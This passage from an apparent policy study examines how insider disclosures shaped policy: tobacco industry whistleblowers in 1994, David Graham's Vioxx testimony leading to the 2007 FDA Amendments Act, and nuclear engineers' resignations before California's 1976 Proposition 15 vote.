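The danger of smoking was already public, since the Surgeon General had tied it to lung cancer in 1964. The insiders revealed how much the companies had known while denying it, which was new by Birkland's test of novelty and bears on who was to blame.

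### Which came first in the spring of 1994

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a House subcommittee were both pursuing the industry before any of the three insiders spoke in public.

| Date in 1994 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | FDA commissioner David Kessler says the agency may claim authority over cigarettes; its investigators contact DeNoble |
| March | DeNoble meets the staff of Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chairs the subcommittee |
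| March 25 | Kessler tells the subcommittee that companies may be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted |
| March 31 | Waxman releases DeNoble's 1983 paper and says he will ask seven company heads to testify |
| April 14 | The seven chief executives testify under oath |
| April 28 | DeNoble testifies |
| About May 7 | The *New York Times* publishes the first report on Williams's papers |
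| May 17 | Hearings on Williams's papers are due to open |
| May | Mississippi sues the tobacco companies |

Officials were already looking for people like DeNoble, so he did not put nicotine on the agenda. He told the FDA's investigators at first that he had signed a secrecy agreement. His disclosure also fails Birkland's simultaneity condition, because Waxman's staff and Kessler heard from him weeks before the public did. Still, the release of his paper may have helped Waxman press the company heads to appear, since Waxman announced both at the same time.

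Williams's case comes close to a natural experiment. By 1990 he had decided to make his papers public, but he failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-smoking group or a federal prosecutor. In 1993 his lawyer approached the company about a settlement, and the company obtained a court order forbidding Williams to discuss the papers. In the spring of 1994 Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew copies to Washington and gave them to Waxman. House hearings on the papers had been scheduled within about ten days of the first newspaper report.

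Nobody had wanted the same papers earlier. Since then, the FDA had opened its inquiry and the company heads had sworn that nicotine was not addictive. Williams also had better help in 1994, because Moore and Scruggs had access to Congress and a private jet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. It still shows that a disclosure may achieve little when no official has a use for it.

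Waxman chose when to hold his hearings, which made them discretionary in Howlett's terms, unlike the scheduled windows that AI insiders faced before a summit or a governor's deadline. But the executives' testimony had an effect similar to that of a deadline. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* lists Sandefur among the witnesses. Each executive made a firm denial on the record, and three weeks later the public could read a 1963 memo that contradicted Sandefur's denial.

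Smoking deaths are scattered and routine, so at the April 14 hearing Waxman asked his audience to imagine two full jumbo jets crashing every day (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The comparison describes the deaths as if they were a focusing event.

### How much attention rose

*Patterns in the politics of drugs and tobacco* (Fogarty and Monogan, 2018) has the best long series on tobacco, with monthly counts of news coverage and congressional activity from 1981 to 2010. The *New York Times* ran an average of 71 tobacco stories a month, with a peak of 204. Congress averaged 1.4 actions a month, counting bills introduced, hearings and laws, and never took more than 13 in a month.

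Waxman's subcommittee alone held or scheduled five days of tobacco hearings between March 25 and May 20, 1994, about twice the number of actions of every kind that Congress would take in an average eight weeks. Kessler appeared first, before any insider testified. Only the hearings planned for May clearly resulted from a disclosure.

Fogarty and Monogan used their counts to test the effect of Supreme Court rulings, not the disclosures. They estimated that the Court's March 2000 decision against the FDA added about 39 stories that month, almost four actions by Congress and nearly two by President Clinton. The estimate for Congress is imprecise. Clinton's attention dropped back in April, while the press and Congress took several months to return to their earlier levels. A second tobacco ruling, in 2001, had no measurable effect.

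Their model also estimates which institution leads the others. Past news coverage helped predict what presidents did about tobacco, but not what Congress did. A month of headlines about leaked papers would therefore not ordinarily have been enough to move Congress, which matters for insiders who count on the press. This finding fits Howlett's Canadian result and the response to Wigand.

CBS held back Wigand's interview in the autumn of 1995 because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. The *Wall Street Journal* then published his sealed deposition on January 26, 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on February 4. Three days later Lautenberg asked on the Senate floor for open hearings. He added that the House was unlikely to hold any, because the new chairman of its Commerce Committee, Thomas Bliley, represented Richmond, Virginia,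 the city where Philip Morris had its research centre.

### The regulator's route

Under American law, a product can count as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body. Kessler therefore needed evidence of what the companies intended, and company insiders were the obvious source. In his *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* of March 25 (Kessler, 1994), he could say only that accumulating evidence suggested companies "may intend" to sustain addiction.

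DeNoble met Kessler in April and later gave the FDA an affidavit. Wigand met Kessler in secret and explained how companies chemically altered nicotine to strengthen its effect, according to PBS. Ian Uydess, another former Philip Morris scientist, told the FDA in 1996 that the company manipulated nicotine levels.

The FDA proposed its rule in 1995 and issued it in 1996. It restricted advertising and sales to keep cigarettes from children, an aim that was popular even in tobacco-growing states. Kessler and his staff had first persuaded Vice President Al Gore and then Clinton to support it.

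In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule by five votes to four. It held that Congress had never meant to give the agency authority over tobacco. The insiders' evidence concerned the companies' intentions, so it could not help show what Congress had intended. The FDA had a smaller success with a programme that tied certain federal grants to states' efforts to stop shops selling cigarettes to minors.

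### Two attempts at a law

Waxman lost his chairmanship, and with it the power to call hearings, when Republicans won the House in November 1994, so in July 1995 he used the House floor instead. He had internal Philip Morris research papers printed in the Congressional Record (*Tobacco and America's Youth*, 1995). He also quoted a Lorillard executive who had told Waxman's subcommittee in March 1994 that nicotine levels simply followed tar levels. Waxman said Philip Morris's researchers had been trying to break that link (Congressional Record, 1995).

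In June 1997 the states and the major companies agreed to what they called a global settlement. It was a detailed legislative proposal, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Powers and Duties* (2021), so it needed an act of Congress. In January 1998 five chief executives testified before the House Commerce Committee. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) noted that this time they had to answer for internal documents and for admissions by a smaller company, the Liggett Group.

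John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, sponsored a tougher version of the deal, which the companies opposed. His bill failed in the Senate in June 1998, when supporters fell short of the sixty votes needed to end debate. It failed despite evidence from company documents, a president who wanted a law and lawsuits by forty states, which is more support than most disclosures get.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 finally gave the FDA the authority that the Court had said it lacked. Waxman introduced it in the House. Fogarty and Monogan describe it as widely thought to be a response to the 2000 ruling, though it took nine years and a Democratic president and Congress to pass. It became law fifteen years after the executives' testimony, far beyond Birkland's two-year limit. DeNoble, Williams and Wigand contributed to the public understanding behind the act,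 but nothing they did explains when it passed.

### The states go to court

Smokers and their families had brought more than 800 lawsuits against the industry since the 1950s, and the companies had won nearly all of them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Demonize*. The institute criticizes the settlement, but other accounts agree on the industry's record. Mississippi tried a different argument in May 1994, when Moore sued to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. The companies could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen to smoke, but the state had made no such choice.

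The number of states that followed is the clearest rise in this case:

- **May 1994:** one state was suing.
- **February 1996:** five were, by Lautenberg's count.
- **Summer 1997:** forty were, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

Most of this increase came after the *Journal* printed Wigand's deposition, but also after the FDA issued its rule and while the first states were doing well enough to attract others. The later suits added claims of fraud and racketeering, which depend on showing that the companies knew one thing and told the public another. Williams's papers supplied such evidence.

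In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, promising them about $206 billion over 25 years. Mississippi and three other states had already settled separately for about $40 billion. The agreement restricted cigarette advertising and marketing and funded a new anti-smoking foundation, now called the Truth Initiative. Viscusi and Hersch describe it as the industry's first major payout from litigation after decades of success in court.

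The agreement was a lasting output, since the payments continue every year, but it had serious weaknesses. It did not say how states should spend the money, and the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* reports that their spending varied widely. Derthick, a political scientist, sets out the critics' case that the parties made public policy in private to suit themselves and protected the big manufacturers from new competitors.

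Nautilus credits the agreement with a major effect on smoking. American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6 percent. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and changing habits also contributed to these declines. In 2007 the National Academies concluded that the industry's political and commercial power remained substantial after the disclosures.

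### The settlement as a focusing event

The political scientist Robert Wood treated the settlement itself as a focusing event in a 2006 article, *Tobacco's Tipping Point*, though it is an unusual candidate. According to the reference page *Focusing Event*, Wood's own list of a focusing event's characteristics begins with suddenness, but Americans had been arguing about a national tobacco deal for seventeen months before the states signed one. Lawyers also planned the settlement, whereas Birkland looks for events that the main actors do not control. The settlement did no harm either, although it publicly confirmed that the industry had a great deal to answer for.

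Wood's approach fits the state legislatures better. Congress had no decision to make after November 1998, but 46 legislatures had new money to allocate. The settlement opened a policy window in each of them, and health campaigners could argue that tobacco money should pay for tobacco control. Reese and Hilson (2014) analysed 85 articles about these spending decisions in the main newspapers of Arkansas and Georgia from 1997 to 2000. New revenue was a theme in 95 percent of the Arkansas articles and 89 percent of the Georgia articles. These percentages are high partly because the study selected stories about spending. Still, once the money arrived, the main question before legislators was no longer what the companies had hidden.

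The settlement was both the main result of the earlier disclosures and lawsuits and the event that put tobacco on state agendas. A disclosure can set off a chain of events in which a court or regulator produces the next one years after the insider has dropped out of the news.

### Why the papers lasted longer than the testimony

Williams's papers appeared in the press in May 1994, and that month someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, as PBS recounts. In January 1995 a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer tried to use the documents as evidence, arguing that papers in a public university's library could not be secret. The judge was not persuaded, and Brown & Williamson, which now knew where the documents were, demanded that the university remove them, according to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing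 out the truth*.

Despite the demand, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of papers by Glantz's team on July 19, 1995. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the series, and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how company lawyers had chosen research projects. The team also drew on material from Congress and from a former director of Brown & Williamson's parent company, so it could compare sources. Wigand said that executives had denied researching nicotine's effects, and in February 1996 *60 Minutes* supported his account with the documents, which contained that research.

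A memo could go from a hearing to a court, a medical journal and a television programme within two years without anyone having to persuade its author to appear again, but witnesses had to keep testifying. DeNoble testified to Congress in 1994 and later gave evidence, under subpoena, in the racketeering suit that the Justice Department filed in 1999.

Each appearance also gave company lawyers another chance to attack the insider personally. Scruggs had bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month, and a company lawyer questioned Williams at length about this. The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported that Brown & Williamson planned, at a 1999 trial, to bring up payments to Wigand from a plaintiff's former lawyer. Attacks on Williams did much less damage to his papers, because the company had all but confirmed that they were genuine by suing him for theft.

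Like the documents, Wigand's deposition lasted. It was in writing and under oath, newspapers could print it, and lawyers could still use it in the 1999 trial. Documents also have gaps, and Wigand's testimony was most valuable on matters the company had kept out of its records. If a lawyer did rewrite the minutes of that research meeting, for example, the files would contain only the rewritten version, and only someone who had been in the room could report the difference.

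The settlement then required the companies to release internal documents, which made the insiders' copies a small part of a much larger collection. Researchers soon used it to study new questions. Apollonio and Bero (2007) searched the online archives to identify industry front groups that posed as public interest groups. Landman and Glantz found about 500 documents on the industry's interest in Glantz himself. An insider today who has documents but no hearing at which to present them could reasonably prefer to use them in a lawsuit, since a court case can last for years and may force the company to produce more.

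### Whether change needed insiders

Some evidence suggests that the companies would have lost without the insiders. Kessler announced his inquiry before any insider went public. Moore had the papers when he sued, but the idea that a state could recover its medical costs did not depend on them. Florida and Massachusetts also passed statutes to make such claims easier. Spill, Licari and Ray (2001), in *Taking on tobacco*, studied the timing of the states' suits and described the attorneys general as policy entrepreneurs in their own right, driven partly by partisan self-interest. The prospect of large sums of money was another incentive, and it grew as more states joined.

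Spill and colleagues also found that crises and events clearly mobilised the attorneys general, so the disclosures may have played a part. PBS's *Jeffrey Wigand* calls Wigand's evidence one of the most important turning points in the Mississippi case. This is a journalist's judgement and cannot be tested. Earlier lawsuits offer a rough comparison, since plaintiffs sued for four decades without inside evidence and almost always lost. But the states changed the legal argument and gained inside evidence in the same month, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

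Lawyers might also have obtained the documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant papers. But Williams's job had been to help identify the papers his firm's client wanted to protect, and the company's lawyers were claiming privilege over them. Without him, the public would probably have learned of the 1963 memo much later, if at all. That delay could have mattered to the states that had to decide in 1996 and 1997 whether to join.

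The claim about Kessler is the weaker half of the rival explanation. He was determined and had the president's support and help from DeNoble, Wigand and Uydess, but his rule still failed in court. The companies had signed the settlement sixteen months before that ruling.

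## David Graham and Vioxx, 2004 to 2007

David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, accused his own agency, whereas the tobacco insiders had exposed companies and the FDA had used their evidence. On November 18, 2004, seven weeks after Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA could not protect the public from another such drug. Almost three years later, Congress gave the agency new safety powers in a law that legislators had to pass by a deadline for a different reason.

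### The drug and its withdrawal

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford University researcher, told the committee that these complications killed about 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx (rofecoxib) belonged to a newer class called COX-2 inhibitors, which companies developed to relieve pain without that damage. Vioxx relieved pain no better than the roughly thirty similar drugs already on sale, so safety was the main reason to prescribe it.

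The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. One of its medical reviewers had noted a theoretical risk of heart attacks and written that only a larger database could settle the question.

A trial called VIGOR, which Merck had started before the approval, supplied some of the missing data in 2000. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or Vioxx at twice the usual top dose. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems and five times as many heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, estimated for the senators that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent about 24 stomach or bowel events, eight of them serious, and cause six extra heart attacks.

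Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had not caused the difference. Psaty said this explanation was not credible. He calculated that even if naproxen worked as well as aspirin, Vioxx must have raised the risk by about 380 percent. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the label did not mention them until April 2002, and then only under "Precautions", a weaker heading than "Warnings". Merck kept advertising the drug, which earned $2.5 billion in 2003.

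Merck's explanation no longer held after a later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug prevented colon polyps. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks and strokes at about twice the rate of those on the placebo, and the difference appeared after 18 months. The trial's outside safety board alerted Merck on September 23, 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30. About 2 million Americans were taking it, which made this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in U.S. history, according to *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*.

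The withdrawal fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. It was sudden and rare, the harm fell on an identifiable group of patients, and the FDA learned of the withdrawal only three days before the public did. The injuries had accumulated for five years, and no doctor could say which heart attacks the drug had caused, so the harm was not tied to a particular date until Merck's announcement.

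### How Graham counted the victims

Graham had worked at the FDA for 20 years and was associate director for science in its Office of Drug Safety. He had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, and 10 of them had been withdrawn. After VIGOR, he began a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California. It covered 1.39 million patients' records, including those of 26,748 patients who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex, a rival COX-2 inhibitor, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death of those on Celebrex, and patients on the lower dose had 1.5 times the risk.

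In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster that advised against any use of the high dose. He testified that his managers threatened to stop him presenting it unless he changed his conclusions. The head of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested changing them because the agency was not planning such a warning. Graham softened the wording. Charles Grassley, who chaired the Finance Committee and would write to OpenAI about its whistleblowers twenty years later, made the dispute public in October.

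Graham gave the committee two estimates of the harm in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004). Using the Kaiser results, he calculated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He then applied the increases in risk from Merck's own trials, VIGOR and APPROVe, to the Americans who had used the drug over five years, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases. He thought 30 to 40 percent of these had been fatal, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

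Graham preferred the higher range because the FDA itself regarded randomised trials as the best evidence. He compared the number to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. Henry Waxman had made a similar comparison for smoking in 1994.

### The replies

Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the FDA as acting director of the Office of New Drugs, told the senators that "these are not real deaths". She meant that the deaths were estimates from a mathematical model that relied on assumptions. She also said that deaths in the two arms of VIGOR were equal, and that Vioxx was the only drug of its type with a proven benefit for the stomach. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, called all such estimates speculation. He said that people have heart attacks for many reasons, and that in APPROVe the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of continuous use.

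The size of the estimate depends heavily on this last point. If Gilmartin was right, patients who took Vioxx for a few weeks faced no extra danger, and a calculation that counted them would be much too high. Singh disagreed, saying that the gap in VIGOR began to open at about six weeks. Psaty thought the evidence was too thin to say when the risk began. Graham's own two estimates differed by a factor of three to five, which is another reason to treat any single figure with caution. But even 28,000 cases would have been a disaster, and Gilmartin had no estimate from Merck to offer when Grassley asked for one.

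The Kaiser study also had ordinary limitations. It observed patients without randomly assigning them to drugs, and it adjusted for 23 risk factors but had no data on obesity. One co-author had been a paid consultant for Pfizer, which made Celebrex. Graham said safeguards in the study's design prevented the consulting work from affecting the result.

Some FDA officials also attacked Graham personally. According to news reports on the morning of the hearing, the agency called him a maverick who did not follow its protocols. Steven Galson, who ran its drug centre, described his research as "junk science", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reported that FDA managers also made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit him. These attacks made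 Graham's accusation that the agency suppressed inconvenient safety findings more believable.

### How the blame moved from Merck to the FDA

Graham did not cause the withdrawal. Gilmartin said that the Kaiser study "played no role" in it, and the dates support him, since the safety board's call came a week before Merck acted. The withdrawal and Graham's testimony seven weeks later were therefore two separate potential focusing events. The withdrawal led to the hearing, and the testimony influenced whom the senators blamed.

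Merck could easily have been the main target, because senators had binders of its internal documents, including e-mails from 1997 about how to design trials. One Merck scientist had written that if a trial barred patients from taking aspirin, those on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". Gilmartin answered that Merck's scientists believed at the time that older painkillers protected the heart, and had no theory that Vioxx harmed it.

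The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the printed record of the hearing, contains plenty of questions about Merck's conduct, but the senators kept returning to the regulator:

- Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, described the FDA's record as the larger issue and cited Graham's written testimony before Graham had spoken.
- Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican, opened by praising the agency's high standards. After hearing how managers had treated Graham, he asked whether the FDA had a structural problem.
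- Max Baucus, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Graham, Psaty and Singh whether the drug safety office needed more independence. All three said yes. He put the question to Kweder, who had no objection, and then to Merck's chief executive.
- Grassley told Gilmartin that the inquiry was not only about his company, adding, "We are talking about a process of government here".

Graham had blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so taking action meant admitting its own mistake. The safety office could only try to persuade it. He also said the agency treated drug companies as clients.

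Graham's statistical argument was weaker. He said the FDA considered a drug safe until there was 95 percent certainty that it was not, and compared this to calling a pistol unloaded when 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets. But the 95 percent standard concerns how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed, so a result that falls short of it does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that the drug is dangerous. He was still right that a strict test, which protects patients from drugs that don't work, exposes them to harmful ones when it is used to judge safety.

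Graham was only one reason that attention shifted. Earlier in 2004, FDA managers had held back another reviewer's finding that antidepressants were risky for children, and Grassley saw the two cases as a pattern. Blaming the regulator also suited senators who disliked the prospect of lawsuits against Merck. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who defended the company, complained that the hearing's questions mostly concerned FDA approvals, which belonged to another committee. Grassley justified his jurisdiction by noting that Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes his committee oversaw, had paid for Vioxx.

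Later coverage and inquiries continued to focus on the FDA. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet headlined its report *Sen. Grassley Wants "Independent" Drug Safety Function In FDA*. The Senate health committee held two hearings in March 2005, one on whether the approval process was up to the challenge and one called *Ensuring Drug Safety*. According to the National Academies, questions in the press and Congress centred on whether the FDA reviewed drugs too fast and depended too much on industry money. Merck had to answer mainly in court, and agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

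### From a study to a bill

Between November 2004 and May 2007, Congress held at least six hearings on drug safety or the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The last two came during the renewal of those fees, when Congress would have held hearings anyway. The other four, held over two years, were a modest response to what Graham called possibly the greatest drug safety catastrophe in history. Attention to drug safety continued mostly because of slower work outside the hearings.

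Before Graham testified, the FDA had announced a five-step plan that included public meetings with outside advisers and a study by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. His testimony did not cause the study, though the withdrawal and the October dispute probably did. Graham told the senators to expect nothing meaningful from the study. He recalled that a panel in the late 1970s had recommended a separate drug safety body with full powers, and that nobody had created it.

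In February 2005 the advisers spent three days on Vioxx, Celebrex and a third COX-2 inhibitor, Pfizer's Bextra. They voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell Vioxx again, but Merck never did. In April the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, one of five drugs that Graham had told the senators needed a serious look. Kweder had testified that she saw no particular reason to worry about those five.

The Institute of Medicine's committee reported on the drug safety system in 2006. It declined to judge whether there was a drug safety crisis and did not review how Merck or the FDA had handled particular drugs (Institute of Medicine 2007, the book version). It found that the FDA lacked the resources for its work, and that government funding for reviewing new drugs had stayed roughly flat after inflation since companies began paying fees, according to the chapter *Resources for the Drug Safety System*.

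Senators had also proposed a bill on drug safety and innovation, S. 3807, and the health committee held a hearing on it in November 2006 (*Building a 21st Century FDA*, 2007). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. By then, Birkland's two-year mark had passed without a change in the law.

### Why the renewal date mattered

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. Congress has to renew it every five years, so the 2007 deadline had been known since 2002. At first the FDA could spend the money only on reviewing new drugs, and review times fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months in 1994. The renewals of 1997 and 2002 let it spend a little of the money on drugs already on sale.

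By 2007 the agency could not easily do without the fees. They had grown from 9.7 percent of its human drug budget in 1994 to 44.7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010). Together with similar fees on medical devices, they supplied 18 percent of the agency's total budget. Both fee programmes expired on October 1, 2007.

The practical deadline was even earlier because the FDA had to give staff 60 days' notice of layoffs, so it pressed Congress to finish by August 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Legislation in the 110th Congress*, the agency avoided sending the notices by drawing on its reserves, but it had to freeze hiring.

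Drug companies could normally have opposed safety rules by waiting, but now they needed the fees renewed, because without reviewers nobody would approve their new products. In May 2007, Caroline Loew of the industry's main lobby group urged Congress, in testimony to a House subcommittee, to renew the fees as quickly as possible. She also accepted targeted changes to the FDA's authority over labels, follow-up studies and distribution (Loew, 2007, *Testimony of Caroline J. Loew, Ph.D*). Safety campaigners also saw the renewal as an opportunity. Pink Sheet reported the Institute of Medicine committee's view in *PDUFA IV Is “Golden Opportunity” To Improve Drug Safety Funding And Staff*.

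The Senate passed its bill on May 9, and the House passed its own on July 11. President George W. Bush signed the combined Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on September 27, three days before the fees ran out and nearly three years after the withdrawal of Vioxx.

Congress would have passed some law that month even without Vioxx or Graham, and the Congressional Research Service calls the fee renewal the primary impetus. The law's safety provisions still need explaining. The 2002 renewal, which followed no comparable scandal, had let the FDA spend fees on a drug's safety for up to three years after approval. Merck withdrew Vioxx more than five years after its approval. The 2007 act removed the three-year limit, added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years, and devoted a title to drugs already on sale.

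Vioxx probably accounts for most of that difference. The Congressional Research Service cites the publicity about Vioxx, not Graham, to explain why safety after approval became a larger concern. Graham's influence is easier to see in the direction of the reform, which gave the regulator more power rather than, for example, increasing penalties for companies. He had not timed his testimony to the renewal, which was 34 months away, and did not need to, because by the time of the renewal there was already an official study of the problem and a draft bill.

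The fixed date also had drawbacks. The last-minute rush forced legislators to compromise on many specific issues, Wechsler wrote in *Pharmaceutical Executive*. Grassley, who was not on the committee that wrote the Senate bill, had to seek changes on the floor. The Congressional Record's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2007* (2007) includes his amendment to clarify the safety office's authority, but the final act left that office inside the drug centre, without the independent power he and Graham wanted.

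### What the law gave and what it left

| Complaint at the 2004 hearing | What the 2007 act did |
|---|---|
| Merck and the FDA took almost two years to agree on a new label | Gave the FDA power to require label changes |
| Companies began only about 40 percent of the follow-up studies they had promised | Let the FDA require studies after approval |
| Unfavourable trials often stayed unpublished | Expanded the public database of trials and results |
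| The FDA took advice from experts whom companies paid | Added rules on conflicts of interest |
| The safety office had to persuade the office that approved the drug | Kept the arrangement |

The new safety powers took effect in March 2008 and included risk-management programmes for particular drugs, known as REMS, which can restrict who may prescribe or supply a medicine. The act also required the FDA to build a national system that uses health care data to look for dangers in products already on sale. The agency launched this system in 2008 as the Sentinel Initiative, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Sentinel is meant to do routinely the kind of analysis that took Graham and Kaiser nearly three years for one drug.

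The asthma drug Serevent, another of Graham's five, illustrates how the power to require studies works. He had complained to the senators that a trial of whether it increased asthma deaths had stopped early without a definite answer. In 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of Serevent and similar drugs to run large new trials. These settled a question that had been open for years, and the results were more favorable to the drugs than Graham had been. The trials found no significant increase in serious asthma events when patients took the drugs with an inhaled steroid, and in 2017 the agency removed its strongest warning from the combined inhalers.

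Some critics thought Congress had gone too far. In June 2007, *Dying for FDA Reform* (Miller and Conko, 2007) predicted that the proposals would harm patients by making it harder to approve promising drugs. Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, had similarly warned at the 2004 hearing that an agency under attack would become slow and cautious. The concern is reasonable, because patients who die waiting for a drug are even harder to count than those Vioxx killed. It applies less to powers the FDA would use after approval, although companies may invest less in a drug that the agency could later restrict.

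Other critics thought the act did too little. Several former heads of the FDA wanted the Treasury to fund the agency directly, so that it would not depend on the companies it regulated. Congress instead increased that dependence by taking the extra $225 million for drug safety from company fees. The deadline that led Congress to pass the reforms had existed only because the FDA relied on those fees, and the act set the next deadline for October 1, 2012.

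## Nuclear engineers in 1976 and James Hansen in 1988

In February 1976, three engineers resigned from General Electric to campaign for California's June ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. Voters rejected it by two to one, but a week before the vote the legislature had passed a milder law that still keeps new reactors out of the state. During a heat wave in June 1988, NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. His warning reached far more people than the engineers' did, yet Congress has never capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions.

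### Four resignations before a vote

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were middle managers at General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard designed control rooms, Minor was responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed containment devices, which are meant to hold in radiation after an accident. They called in the press and said they would work full time for Proposition 15, which was already on the June ballot.

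In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste storage were all unsafe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He told reporters that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had shaken him because he had thought "we had built in overkill". All three engineers also objected to American plans to sell reactors abroad and to India's test of a nuclear explosive.

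TIME questioned the timing of the resignations but not the men's sincerity, and noted that they presented no new arguments. General Electric said the engineers had never raised any broad concern with management, which they disputed. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group devoted to human relationships and reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" him to the hazards. Their membership does not make them wrong about reactors, but people who resign to join a campaign are not reporting an unexpected event, and Birkland would exclude their resignations for the same reason he excludes rallies.

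Bridenbaugh's worries about containment were more specific than the group's public statements suggested. They concerned the Mark I, a General Electric design used in several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three of which melted down after the 2011 tsunami. The accident doesn't simply prove him right, because he told ABC News that year that he believed the plant's owners had eventually dealt with the flaws that made him resign.

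Robert Pollard, like David Graham in the Vioxx case, worked for the regulator. He was a project manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and coordinated its review of the Indian Point plant north of New York City. He handed in his resignation on January 13. According to the NRC, its chairman, William Anders, learned of it a few minutes later, on camera, from Mike Wallace of CBS. The press reported the resignation in February, about a week after the San Jose engineers' announcement.

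TIME's *Weighing the Evidence* quoted Pollard's description of Indian Point as "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, which built the plant, replied that it had run for twelve years without harming the public. That was true but weak evidence of safety. If serious accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a plant that averages one every four years still has about a 5 percent chance of running for twelve years without any. The plant's record could rule out frequent accidents, but not a small yearly chance of a catastrophe.

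Pollard's case was easier to check than the San Jose engineers'. His *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, dated February 6, 1976, matched problems to the agency's own regulations, starting with the rules for sealing off the pipes that pass through a containment building.

On February 18 the four engineers testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. John Pastore, the Rhode Island senator who chaired it, had promoted nuclear power for two decades, so the committee was an unfriendly venue in Baumgartner and Jones's sense. But his confidence was weakening. The previous December he had said on the Senate floor that after one major disaster "we would close down the whole caboodle", according to *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, a column by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The NRC (1976) told a congressman in March that its commissioners and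 staff had investigated the engineers' charges in great detail.

No federal law on reactor safety followed. In 1978 Congress did protect nuclear workers who report safety violations, though nothing clearly ties that law to the resignations.

### A defeat and a law in the same week

Proposition 15 set two main conditions. Congress had to repeal, or the utilities had to waive, a federal law that limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million. The California legislature also had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that reactors' safety systems worked and that their waste could be stored without harm. If either condition was not met, existing plants would have to cut their output, and all of them could close by June 1987, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976).

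On June 2, six days before the vote, the legislature enacted three bills of its own.

| Subject | Proposition 15 | The laws of June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants running or under construction | Cut to 60 percent of capacity, then by a further 10 percent a year | Exempt |
| New plants | Banned unless two-thirds of the legislature found them safe | Banned until the federal government approves a way to dispose of high-level waste and, for plants that need it, to reprocess fuel |
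| Limit on accident liability | Had to go | Untouched |
| Reactor accidents | Proof of safety systems by full testing | A study of building reactors underground |

The measure lost by 67.5 percent to 32.5 percent. Opponents had $7 million against about $1 million for supporters, and a federal energy agency had shipped nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to the state in April. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had campaigned against the measure, and its analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, concluded that voters had found it too drastic. The new laws made that view easier to hold because they already put some controls on nuclear power.

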